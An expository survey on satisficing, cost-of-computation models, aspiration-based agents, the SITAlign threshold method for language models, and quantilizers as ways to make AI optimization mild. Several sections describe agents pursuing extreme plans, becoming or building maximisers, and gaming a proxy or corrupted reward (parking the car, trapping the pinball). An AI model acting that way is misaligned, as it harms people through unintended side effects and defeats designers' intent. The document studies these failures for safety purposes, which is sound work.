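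Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

where Pr is the probability of each state and input, and the utility u depends on both the action and the complexity.

In the main example of *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, by Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), someone has to say whether a number is prime. A right answer pays $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. If there is no charge for thinking, a maximiser works out the answer however long the number is. If running time is charged for, the best program may be a "quick-and-dirty" test, which is usually right and passes if it finds no answer in a short time.

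In a version from Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000 and passing again earns $1. Answering is then better than passing only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure, and even certainty is worth only $1 more than passing. An agent that expects the test to cost more than $1 should therefore pass without trying it.

If the number is prime, the best program is one that immediately outputs "prime", and an agent that knew all of mathematics would pick that program and have nothing to compute. Halpern and Pass avoid this problem by including impossible states, such as one in which a composite number counts as prime or a slow program finishes quickly. The agent's probabilities over these states represent its uncertainty about calculations it has not done.

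A charge on running time accounts for effort, which a charge per bit of information ignores. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number between 1 and 1000, locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The secret contains about ten bits of information whether or not the agent knows the first 20 digits, because those digits reveal nothing about it. But they cut the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so an agent charged for running time would value them highly.

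The framework also gives a reason to stick with familiar options. Halpern and Pass cite Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those already enrolled in a plan chose a new one much less often than newly arrived faculty did. Someone who already has an acceptable plan may reasonably decide that studying the others is not worth the effort. Likewise, a ticket agent with a threshold of 0.8 that starts with a familiar plan worth 0.85 never searches. This looks very much like the mildness people want, provided the familiar plan is safe.

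Because the cost can take any form, the framework covers hard limits as well as steady prices. In the formal version of the primality example, the first 2²⁰ steps of computation are free and going beyond them costs 10, as much as a right answer earns, which amounts to a deadline. Halpern and colleagues contrast charging for computation with limiting it, and point out that a suitable charge can lead an agent to choose a program of any given size.

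They also report simulations in which a tight limit on memory lowers the agent's average payoff surprisingly little. Each round, an agent chooses between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 or −1, depending on a hidden condition that changes on average once every thousand rounds. The agent gets noisy hints about the condition only when it takes the risky action. With perfect knowledge of the condition, it could average 0.5 per round. A simple automaton with five memory states averages more than 0.4, and one with two states averages more than 0.15. This is a single, rather forgiving task, but the result counts against the assumption that an agent has to think hard to do well.

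### Does a price per nat amount to a number of draws?

Ortega and Braun use a similar search to connect the cost of thinking with the KL penalty. An agent draws balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps the highest number it has seen, minus 0.02 for each draw. The numbers run from 1 to 10, with 4 and 5 the most common and 10 coming up about once in 54 draws. Each extra draw raises the expected maximum by less than the one before, so there is a best number of draws. Ortega and Braun put it at 35. Direct calculation gives 34, since the 34th draw adds 0.0201 and the 35th adds 0.0193, but the net value is 8.63 in both cases.

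That is the best the agent can do if it has to fix the number of draws beforehand. If it can look at each ball as it comes, it should stop as soon as it draws a 9 or 10. With this aspiration level, it makes 18 draws on average, about half as many as with the fixed budget, and its net value rises to 8.97.

Ortega and Braun then prove a theorem about the formula for an agent with a KL penalty, in which the probability of option x is proportional to p₀(x) exp(U(x)/λ). Let α = 1/λ be a whole number, and compare this probability with the chance that x is the best of α random draws. The two differ by at most

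exp(−(α − ξ)δ)

where ξ and δ are positive constants. Ortega and Braun conclude that 1/λ tells us how many samples the agent draws before it chooses.

The theorem supports much less than that. It guarantees agreement between agents that are close to being maximisers, but establishes little about mild ones. As α grows, both distributions put all their probability on the best option, so the difference between them vanishes. Any two rules that approach the best option fast enough would satisfy a bound of this kind. The draws can come from any distribution that gives every option some chance, not just from the default. When α is smaller than ξ, the bound is greater than 1, so any two probabilities satisfy it.

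An agent with the KL penalty can behave very differently from one that takes the best of ten draws from the default. Suppose a drastic plan has a default probability of one in a thousand. Its proxy utility is 1, and every other plan's is 0. At λ = 0.1, the agent with the KL penalty takes the drastic plan 96% of the time. The other agent takes it 1% of the time, because the plan must be among its ten draws. Taking the best of ten draws uses only the ranking of the plans, so it ignores how much better one plan scores than another, which the formula takes into account. With continuous values, the formula exactly matches the best of α + 1 draws if an option's utility is the logarithm of the fraction of draws it beats, but a designer has no reason to expect utilities to have that form.

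Charging per draw and charging per nat are therefore different policies. In this example, the charge per draw is the milder one as long as it is high enough. For an agent that knows about the drastic plan, the chance of finding it makes each draw worth 0.001 on average. At c = 0.02 the agent doesn't look for the plan, but if c falls below 0.001 it keeps drawing until it finds it.

### Deciding how long to decide

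Deciding how much to think also takes thinking. If the agent is charged for that too, it has to decide how long to spend deciding, and so on without end. As Ortega and Braun put the objection, an agent with limited resources would have to solve a harder problem than one with unlimited resources, since it must find the best option and also account for the resources used to find it.

Working out when to stop can take considerable extra work, and it takes more as the charge per simulation, c, gets smaller. Hay and colleagues study a choice between an action with a known success rate and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The best policy never runs more than about 1/(4c) simulations, and the time needed to compute that policy grows as 1/c². At c = 0.02, that means at most about ten simulations and some sixty situations to plan for. At c = 0.0001, it means at most about 2,500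 simulations and three million situations.

Ortega and Braun reply that the agent must not reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and cost. This stops the regress, but the agent itself no longer weighs utility against cost. Whoever supplies the resources decides when it stops, so this limit is closer to a hard cap than to a price.

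Halpern and Pass avoid the problem differently, by not charging the agent for finding the best program. They consider this appropriate when agents have learned from experiment or theory how each program behaves on the relevant inputs. In their earlier paper, they concede that even estimating the probability that a program will finish in time takes computation, and they suggest extending the framework so that the programs compute such probabilities too. This only moves the problem, since the agent still has to choose among the extended programs.

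For AI systems, the most practical answer is probably the one in *Learning to select computations*, where the agent learns a policy for choosing computations instead of working one out for each problem. The effort of learning the policy is then spread over many decisions. In the ticket model, for example, comparing a plan with 0.8 takes almost no effort once someone has worked out that 0.8 is the right threshold.

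None of these replies shows that an agent can charge itself for all of its thinking. Each ends the regress with something the agent does not spend resources reconsidering, whether a supply of resources, a known best program or a learned policy. This is not a serious problem for a designer, who can do the calculation beforehand, but it does make satisficers harder to distinguish from maximisers. An agent that keeps using a learned threshold after circumstances have changed is a real satisficer, while one that recalculates the threshold is still maximising.

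### How people search

How people search gives some idea of which kind of agent they resemble. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, ran experiments with New York University students in which each option was an amount of money, written out in words as three or seven additions and subtractions. Each round offered 10, 20 or 40 options, worth about $4 on average and at most $35. The students knew how the values were distributed, and anyone willing to do all the arithmetic could find the best option.

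In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time, at an average loss of $3.12 a round. They missed it in 7% of rounds with ten simple options and in 65% of rounds with forty complicated ones.

A second experiment, with 76 students, tracked the search through the students' clicks. Students were paid for whichever option they had selected at a random, undisclosed moment within two minutes, so they had good reason to keep the best option they had found selected. In about nine rounds out of ten, they never switched to a worse option. For each combination of set size and difficulty, Caplin and colleagues estimated a single threshold value, with students stopping once they found an option above it and searching on until then. This rule fitted between 78% and 90% of decisions, whereas stopping at random would have fitted half.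 A rule of searching for a fixed time did not fit, because students who found a good option early stopped early.

The students might instead have examined every option and made mistakes in the arithmetic. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model of this kind. It predicted that students choosing among forty complicated options would miss the best one 44% of the time, but in the second experiment they missed it 81% of the time. The model also predicted more switches to worse options than the students made.

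Most of these students did search like satisficers. To check whether the students' levels were the best ones, Caplin and colleagues derived the best stopping rule for someone who finds each evaluation costly. As in the ticket model, the best level is the one at which the expected gain from another option equals the cost of evaluating it. The level should be lower when the sums are harder, and should not depend on how many options there are. The table gives the students' estimated levels for the experiment without a time limit, and the cost per option that would make each level the best one if students valued every dollar equally.

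| Number of options | Level, simple sums | Implied cost | Level, complicated sums | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | 32 cents | $8.41 | 48 cents |
| 20 | $11.73 | 21 cents | $8.39 | 49 cents |
| 40 | $16.38 | 6 cents | $10.39 | 29 cents |

The students settled for less when the sums were harder, as they should if they were weighing the cost of thinking. But the number of options also affected their levels. Their levels for the simple sums make sense only if working one out cost 32 cents with ten options and 6 cents with forty, although the arithmetic was the same.

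In the second experiment, further searching became less likely to affect the payment as the two minutes passed, so the best level fell. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students lowered theirs. People's behavior may fall somewhere between the two theories. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing. Caplin and colleagues suggest that their students may have been satisficing for the reason Simon first gave, using a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings without adjusting it carefully to each one.

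## Satisficing as a rule of its own

The agent in the ticket model stops at 0.8 because it has calculated that another draw would cost more than it would gain. An agent can also stop at a good enough option without making such a calculation, which is closer to what Simon had in mind. He saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices assign a value and a probability to every outcome and then maximise. He wanted a rule that an organism could follow with the knowledge and computing power it actually has.

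Simon's rule is to look for outcomes that are good enough, and then for an action that leads to them. A chess player who follows it looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position instead of ranking all the moves. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side, starting from the middle of a game, allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he tried the rule on two such positions, he examined fewer than 100 variations in each.

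The rule also works when the agent can't compare an option's qualities with one another. Someone choosing between jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without having a rate at which to trade one for another. In Simon's version, each quality has its own aspiration level, and the agent accepts an option that reaches every level. A maximizer would first have to combine the three qualities into a single number, and a cost-sensitive optimizer would also need a rate at which to trade that number against its own effort.

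There may be no option that is good enough, or a great many. Simon handles both cases by letting the aspiration level change. It falls when the agent has trouble finding satisfactory options and rises when they are easy to find, so the number of satisfactory options tends to end up near one. An agent can also respond to failure by searching for new options, and Simon calls an organism more persistent the more it does this instead of lowering its level.

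The upward adjustment would be a problem for a powerful AI system. An agent that is better at finding plans finds satisfactory ones more easily, so its level climbs higher, and a very capable agent would end up close to a maximiser. A designer who wants mildness should probably let the level fall but not rise.

### What the rule does without

In an appendix, Simon works out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house. On any day, it equals what the seller can expect to get if the house doesn't sell that day. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability, and the seller has to sell by the third. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. A seller who follows this rule can expect $16,250 if the house doesn't sell on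 the first day, so that is the first day's acceptance price.

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the distribution of offers on every remaining day, which Simon's ordinary seller doesn't have. That seller starts with a high price and adjusts it after watching the offers until one meets it, without ever calculating a probability or estimating what further searching would cost.

Ortega and Braun answered the objection that accounting for limited resources makes an agent's problem harder. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepts the objection and concludes that optimizing under constraints is not bounded rationality at all, according to *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals*, a review of one of his books. His conclusion counts against constrained optimization mainly as a theory of how people think.

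Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) argue in *Satisficing* that the right rule depends on what the agent can know. Under risk, the agent knows the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and optimal search is the standard. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the outcomes beforehand, so there is no best threshold to calculate. They summarise Simon's procedure for such cases: the agent sets a threshold, searches until an option meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, changes the threshold by a fixed amount and continues.

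Their best example is the online market for used cars, which Artinger and Gigerenzer studied in 2016. Nearly all the dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed time, and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A dealer may therefore price two almost identical cars differently because one has been on sale for longer. A standard equilibrium model fits the average price and the spread of prices, but doesn't predict these steps. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors held their prices for a shorter time, so they had adapted the rule to local conditions. The dealers may have learned from experience what waiting costs them, in which case their rule includes a rough estimate of that cost after all.

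A falling level can do well in the ticket model too. Suppose an agent accepts or refuses each ticket as it comes, starting with a level of 0.95 and lowering it by 0.05 after each refusal. On average, it makes 5.3 draws and accepts a plan worth 0.87. If each draw costs 0.02, its net value is 0.76, and the best possible is 0.80, even though the rule ignores the cost. But because it ignores the cost, it would draw just as often at 0.1 per draw, and would get only 0.34 out of a possible 0.55. Choosing 0.95 as the starting level also requires knowing roughly how good plans can be.

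*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten admitting that his theory of how aspirations adapt does not explain where the first aspiration level comes from. It also describes a 2009 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed 98 programs written by computer science students. The programs often changed their thresholds during a search. In one task, the programs of students told to maximise did not differ significantly from those of students told to copy their own way of choosing. So even people who set out to write a maximiser may write something like a satisficer.

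Whether satisficing is ever rational for its own sake is a separate dispute. *We Are Optimizers* describes a house seller who accepts a good enough price to save time for other things. A "genuine" satisficer would stop there even if the time saved had no other use. The paper argues against genuine satisficing and interprets the seller's choice as a form of optimizing. Optimizing is reasonable for someone with the right goal, but a designer's agent may be maximizing the wrong quantity.

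### Three rules under one name

In AI safety, people use the word "satisficer" for at least three rules. Let U be utility and r the aspiration level.

1. Accept any plan whose expected utility, E[U], is at least r.
2. Choose the plan that maximises E[min(U, r)], so that utility above r counts for nothing.
3. Go through the plans in some order and take the first whose score is at least r.

Stuart Armstrong uses the first definition in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. His example is an agent that values each paperclip equally, has a target of 9, and is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten. A commenter points out that this agent would also be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. The second rule would reject this gamble in favour of making nine.

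| Plan | Expected paperclips | Accepted by rule 1 at r = 9? | Expected value when capped at 9 (rule 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| 99% chance of nine | 8.91 | No | 8.91 |
| 90% chance of ten | 9 | Yes | 8.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | Yes | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 10¹⁰¹ for certain | 10¹⁰¹ | Yes | 9 |

The first rule accepts a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing, yet rejects a 99% chance of nine paperclips, while the second ranks the gamble last. But Armstrong notes that an agent following the second rule is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. If it can never be completely certain of having nine paperclips, it has the same reason to keep working forever as the agent that wants at least one pink car.

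The third rule is closest to Simon's. A comment on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) defines it formally using a function that scores each solution, a threshold, and the order in which the agent considers solutions. Together these determine what the agent will do, which the first rule alone does not. If the score is expected utility, the agent takes whichever of the four acceptable plans in the table it considers first.

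Simon's original test was stricter than a test of expected utility, because he required an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. That rules out both the gamble and the 90% chance of ten. It would rule out nearly every action in a world where any plan might fail.

### Extreme plans also qualify

The last plan in the table, which makes 10¹⁰¹ paperclips for certain, passes all of these tests. The main objection to satisficing as a safety measure is that it allows such extreme plans. Arbital considers a rule that accepts any plan with at least 0.95 expected utility for painting one car pink. The rule permits an ordinary paint job, but it also permits a plan that takes whatever extreme measures are needed to reach a 0.99999999 probability of success. The agent may also satisfy the rule by becoming a maximiser or building one.

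Armstrong objects that the definition leaves too much open. The threshold doesn't require a satisficer to make the least effort that will do, though people imagine it behaving that way. A commenter gives the example of an agent satisfied with ten paperclips. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone is only slightly different from making ten paperclips, the agent may do either, depending on which plan its search finds first. A satisficer faces a tie like this whenever several plans are good enough, while exact ties are rare for a maximiser.

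What a satisficer chooses therefore depends mostly on the order in which it searches. Arbital notes that at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random good one. If a planning program returns its plans sorted from best to worst, an agent that takes the first acceptable plan will take the best one, as a maximiser would.

A demanding level can make a satisficer dangerous even if its search is unbiased. Suppose the agent draws plans at random until one meets its level, and one plan in a million is extreme but certain to meet any level. If half of all plans are good enough, the agent picks an extreme one in about two of every million tasks. If the level is so high that only one ordinary plan in a million reaches it, the agent picks an extreme plan half the time.

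### Armstrong's repairs

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong changes the definition of a satisficer. He wants an agent that achieves a goal without making huge changes to the world, with a threshold that depends on how easy the goal is to achieve. He says agents with other goals should gain little by reprogramming it or trading with it, and its existence should make little difference to how well they do. It should also give little help to an agent that maximises the same utility, and put up little resistance to one that minimises it.

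These are requirements, and they don't say how to build the agent. The commenter who formalised the third rule suggests a simpler repair, which is to consider plans in increasing order of effort and harmful side effects. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would then consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. Writing n(x) for the effort and harm of plan x, and u(x) for its score, the agent would solve

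minimise n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ r

This excludes extreme plans as long as n measures effort and harm correctly. But the agent is now optimizing n as hard as it can, so an error in n could lead it to a strange plan that only appears harmless. The commenter would accept a roughly increasing order, partly to keep the search simple.

Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, proposes using two other agents to create a satisficer. The first, the designer, wants the task's utility u to be high and some other utility v to be low. The second, the verifier, decides whether to allow the design, and wants almost exclusively for v to be high. The designer won't propose a satisficer that raises v much, and the verifier won't approve one that lowers it much. Since the designer doesn't know what v is, it should propose a satisficer that has little effect on anything.

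Jessica Taylor objects in the comments that such a satisficer might destroy what people value while leaving the expected value of every v almost unchanged. For example, it could hand the world to an agent with a randomly chosen goal, setting the probabilities so that the gains and losses for each v cancel out. Armstrong answers an earlier version of the objection by arguing that killing everyone would make it much easier for other agents to pursue their goals, so the verifier would count it as a large change. This doesn't address the case where the gains and losses cancel, because the test measures only expected values.

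In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described a "doubly bounded satisficer", which has a lower bound q and an upper bound r on utility. He says this design is not directly useful, but the upper bound addresses the main objection, since a plan can now fail by achieving too much.

### Aiming at a level instead of above it

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed this idea furthest. The project's *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. Exceeding the target is as bad as falling short of it, so maximising fails the task unless the target is the maximum.

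An agent can crudely hit the target by choosing at random between maximising and minimising, with suitably weighted odds. The post gives the example of an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate and measures its success by global mean temperature. The agent might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that make the average temperature correct.

The actual algorithm avoids this by choosing moderate actions where it can. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action. Each action's target is the overall target if the agent can still reach it after that action, and otherwise the nearest total it can reach. The agent then picks one action whose target is at or below the overall target and one whose target is at or above it, and randomises between them so that their targets average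 to the overall target. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range of totals still possible.

In the post's example, an agent wants an expected 2.5 apples. It can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs.

- If it considers staying at home (0 apples) and walking (at least 3), it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack.
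- If it considers public transport, it can expect between 2 and 4 apples. Its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range, so if it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4.

Both plans give 2.5 apples on average. The post proves that the algorithm always hits a feasible target if the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof does not specify which actions the agent considers, and the designers hope to use this freedom to make the agent safer.

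*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The goal is a convex set of acceptable expected totals. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At each step, the agent picks one action freely, adds others that can compensate for it, and gives the first action as much probability as the goal allows.

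Several levels can't always be combined into one without changing the test. A reply in the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post suggests replacing the two requirements E[U₁] > N₁ and E[U₂] > N₂ with a single requirement on the expected value of min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), which is stricter. For example, a coin toss between two apples and two oranges gives one of each on average, but it always leaves the shopper with no apples or no oranges. Dima and colleagues keep the quantities separate throughout.

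The method guarantees that the agent meets the goal in any finite environment where it never returns to an earlier state, as long as the goal is feasible and the agent knows the probabilities. The computation at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions. Before starting, the agent needs a set of reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the goal. In experiments on random tree-shaped environments, the number of policies it had to try appeared to grow only in proportion to the number of quantities. These experiments tested how fast the method runs, but not whether the resulting behaviour is safe.

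Dima and colleagues suggest making the agent safer by favouring actions that stay close to a default policy, or that avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise using these criteria only to make some actions more likely than others, rather than optimizing them fully. They also consider choosing at random among adequate actions a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

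A target for the expected total does not rule out the paperclip gamble. An agent that has to make ten paperclips on average could take a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ and hit its target exactly. Dima and colleagues propose preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low, which would count heavily against this gamble, but the method's guarantee doesn't depend on that preference. The method also doesn't reduce deliberation the way Simon's rule does. With a single quantity, the agent has to work out both the maximising and the minimising policy to know what is feasible, so it thinks at least as much as a maximiser would.

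### Thresholds for a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) applies thresholds to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. It works while the model generates text and needs no retraining.

A test to find a suitable threshold for harmlessness used replies that a seven-billion-parameter model wrote to prompts from a safety dataset. A reward model scored the replies for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, which suggested that there was little need to push the score higher.

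SITAlign also includes a KL penalty for departing from the original model. With one threshold, the probability of choosing the next token z (a word or part of a word) is proportional to

p₀(z) exp((Q₁(z) + μQ₂(z))/λ)

where p₀ is the original model's probability, λ is the price per nat, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected helpfulness and harmlessness of the finished reply. The multiplier μ is zero if the threshold is already met, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. So an exchange rate between the two goals comes back in, but the threshold determines it and the designer doesn't have to. SITAlign only estimates μ, because calculating it exactly for every token would take too long.

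Because the threshold applies to average harmlessness, the model can meet it and still give harmful replies. Suppose the model chooses between two replies that are equally likely by default. The first has a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −20, and the second has a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of −4. At λ = 1 and a threshold of −12, μ is 1/16 and the model gives each reply half the time. If the first reply's helpfulness rose to 5, μ would rise to 1/4 and the proportions would stay the same. The threshold prevents greater helpfulness from leading to more harm, but the model still gives the reply that scores −20 half the time.

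In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of a baseline model, and they set the threshold so that SITAlign would win or tie half the time on the secondary goal. With harmlessness as the secondary goal, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% better than MOD's. With humour as the secondary goal, the improvement was about 10%. MOD did better on the secondary goals, as one would expect, because it keeps trying to increase them. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold reduced helpfulness, while the gain in harmlessness soon levelled off.

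These results support using thresholds to balance goals, at least for small models with GPT-4 as the judge. They are weaker evidence that thresholds make optimization mild, because SITAlign still maximizes its primary reward, restrained only by the KL penalty. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether satisficing reduces the harm from optimizing a flawed reward too hard.

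## A cap on departures instead of a price: quantilizers

An agent penalized for departing from a default will still depart far from it if the gain is large enough. Another view is that safety requires a hard limit on how much more likely any action can become than it was under the default. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has such a limit. It picks an action at random from the best fraction of a default distribution, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing.

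The designer supplies the default p₀, a proxy utility U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the options by expected proxy utility, from best to worst.
2. It goes down the list, adding up default probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. It discards everything below that point, including part of the last option if the total would otherwise exceed q.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and picks an option at random according to the result.

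Suppose there are ten ways to paint the car pink, and q is 0.2.

| Plan | Proxy utility | Default probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and a spare car | 0.9999 | 1% | 5% |
| Three coats and a night watchman | 0.999 | 4% | 20% |
| Three coats at a body shop | 0.995 | 10% | 50% |
| Two coats at a body shop | 0.99 | 15% | 25% |
| Two coats with a spray gun | 0.98 | 20% | 0 |
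| Two coats with a roller | 0.97 | 15% | 0 |
| One coat at a body shop | 0.95 | 15% | 0 |
| One coat with a spray gun | 0.90 | 10% | 0 |
| One coat with a roller | 0.80 | 7% | 0 |
| One coat from a spray can | 0.60 | 3% | 0 |

The first three plans make up 15% of the default, so the agent needs only 5 of the fourth plan's 15 percentage points. The agent's average proxy utility is 0.995, compared with 0.946 for the default. A maximiser would choose the guards and the spare car every time, as would a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A quantilizer with q = 1 follows the default.

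The ticket agent charged 0.02 per draw also ended up with a random plan from the best fifth, so it behaved like a quantilizer with q = 0.2. But the fraction it drew from depended on the charge and on what the tickets were worth, whereas a quantilizer's designer sets q directly.

### The bound, the guarantee and the optimality theorem

If an option survives whole, dividing by q multiplies its probability by 1/q. An option that survives only in part gains less, and a discarded one drops to zero. So for every option x

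p(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q

and no act becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the default. A KL penalty depends on the average of ln(p/p₀) over the agent's choices. The quantilizer instead limits its largest value, to ln(1/q), which matters most for rare disasters.

Now let h(x) be the hidden cost of option x, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose that h is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the bound by h(x) and adding up over all the options gives

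Σ p(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p₀(x) h(x)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the default's. MIRI gives two examples: the limit is ten times the default's cost when q = 0.1 and a hundred times when q = 0.01.

The designer doesn't need to know which options are harmful. Suppose the guards in the car example injure a passer-by, a hidden harm of 1, and the other nine plans cause no hidden harm. The expected hidden harm is then 0.01 for the default, 0.05 for the quantilizer and 1 for the maximiser. Subtracting these from the proxy scores gives a true utility of 0.936 for the default, 0.945 for the quantilizer and about zero for the maximiser.

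Taylor also proved that no other rule can do better if the designer knows only that h is never negative and that its average under the default is at most k. Suppose a rule chooses option x with r times its default probability, p₀(x). That option might carry all the hidden cost, so h(x) could be as high as k/p₀(x), which would make the rule's expected hidden cost r × p₀(x) × k/p₀(x) = rk. To keep the worst case at or below k/q, a rule must therefore give each option a probability of at most p₀(x)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest proxy utility within these limits because it gives the best option its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

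Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a rule has no bound if it gives any probability to an option with zero probability under the default. When the options form a continuum, each individual option has zero probability under the default, so an agent that always picks one option has no guarantee, even if it picks that option by maximising a weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to human behaviour.

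The same reasoning helps a designer choose q. The guaranteed true utility is the quantilizer's expected proxy utility minus k/q. In the car example, the best guarantee is 0.990 (at q = 0.3) if k is 0.001, and 0.968 (at q = 0.65) if k is 0.01. A designer who trusts the default less should therefore depart from it less. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) adds that imitating the default is often best, and that quantilizing is better only if some fairly common options do much better than the average.

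### When plans can be better than they look

The guarantee assumes that a plan can be worse than its proxy score but never better. If plans can also have hidden benefits, large benefits may cancel out large harms in the default's average. Carey shows that if a plan can be better than its score by up to b, the worst-case hidden harm rises from k/q to k/q + (1/q − 1)b. At q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit adds nine units to the worst case.

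If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, the guarantee disappears. Suppose the default chooses each of two plans half the time, and an agent chooses the first 51% of the time and the second 49%. If the first plan has a hidden harm of M and the second a hidden benefit of M, the default breaks even on average while the agent loses 0.02M, which can be arbitrarily large because M has no limit. Carey proves that any agent that departs from the default at all can face such unlimited losses, so only exact imitation has a guarantee.

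Quantilizing is also not the best choice when hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is unlimited. In that case, either maximising the proxy or imitating the default gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that we should assume a fully general, autonomous task can have unlimited good or bad effects, because actions can have complicated consequences far into the future. Quantilizing could still make sense for a narrower task under four conditions: doing somewhat better than a person is enough; everything important is either in the utility function or in the way people already behave; the AI doesn't make huge unseen benefits rarer; and the proxy rewards good plans enough to justify leaving the default. Painting a car probably meets the third condition, because no way of painting one does vast unseen good. Carey thought it an open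 question whether any really important task meets all four.

### Early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested a related agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile displayed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. Each goal tile was worth 0.9 and each empty tile 0.1. The agent explored the grid, picked a tile at random from those whose displayed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there.

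With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged a true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. A standard learning agent that maximised displayed reward averaged 0.01, because it spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. With only one goal tile, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent picks a tile at random and stays on it. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most about 0.06 of a possible reward of 1 per step if at most 0.1% of states are faulty, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state.

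Carey used three harder tasks, with human play as the default. For each task, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q of the human demonstrations, ranked by the proxy, and compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and an agent that learned to maximise the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | True goal | Demonstrations | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
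| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the proxy maximiser in all three tasks. The maximiser parked the car on the right-hand hill, made the robot lean forward until it fell over, and trapped the pinball. Carey shows results for q of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the method description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

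Compared with imitation, the results are much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Video Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition, since trapping the ball can only lower the true score, and quantilizing did not help there. Carey suggests that practice might fall short of the theory because the networks learn from a sample of the default and only approximate the behaviour they are copying. The samples were also small. The best 1% of 380 pinball games, for example, gives a network about four games to learn from.

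### Quantilizers and limits on output

A 2021 post in LessWrong's *Quantilization* collection argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/1024, that is ten bits.

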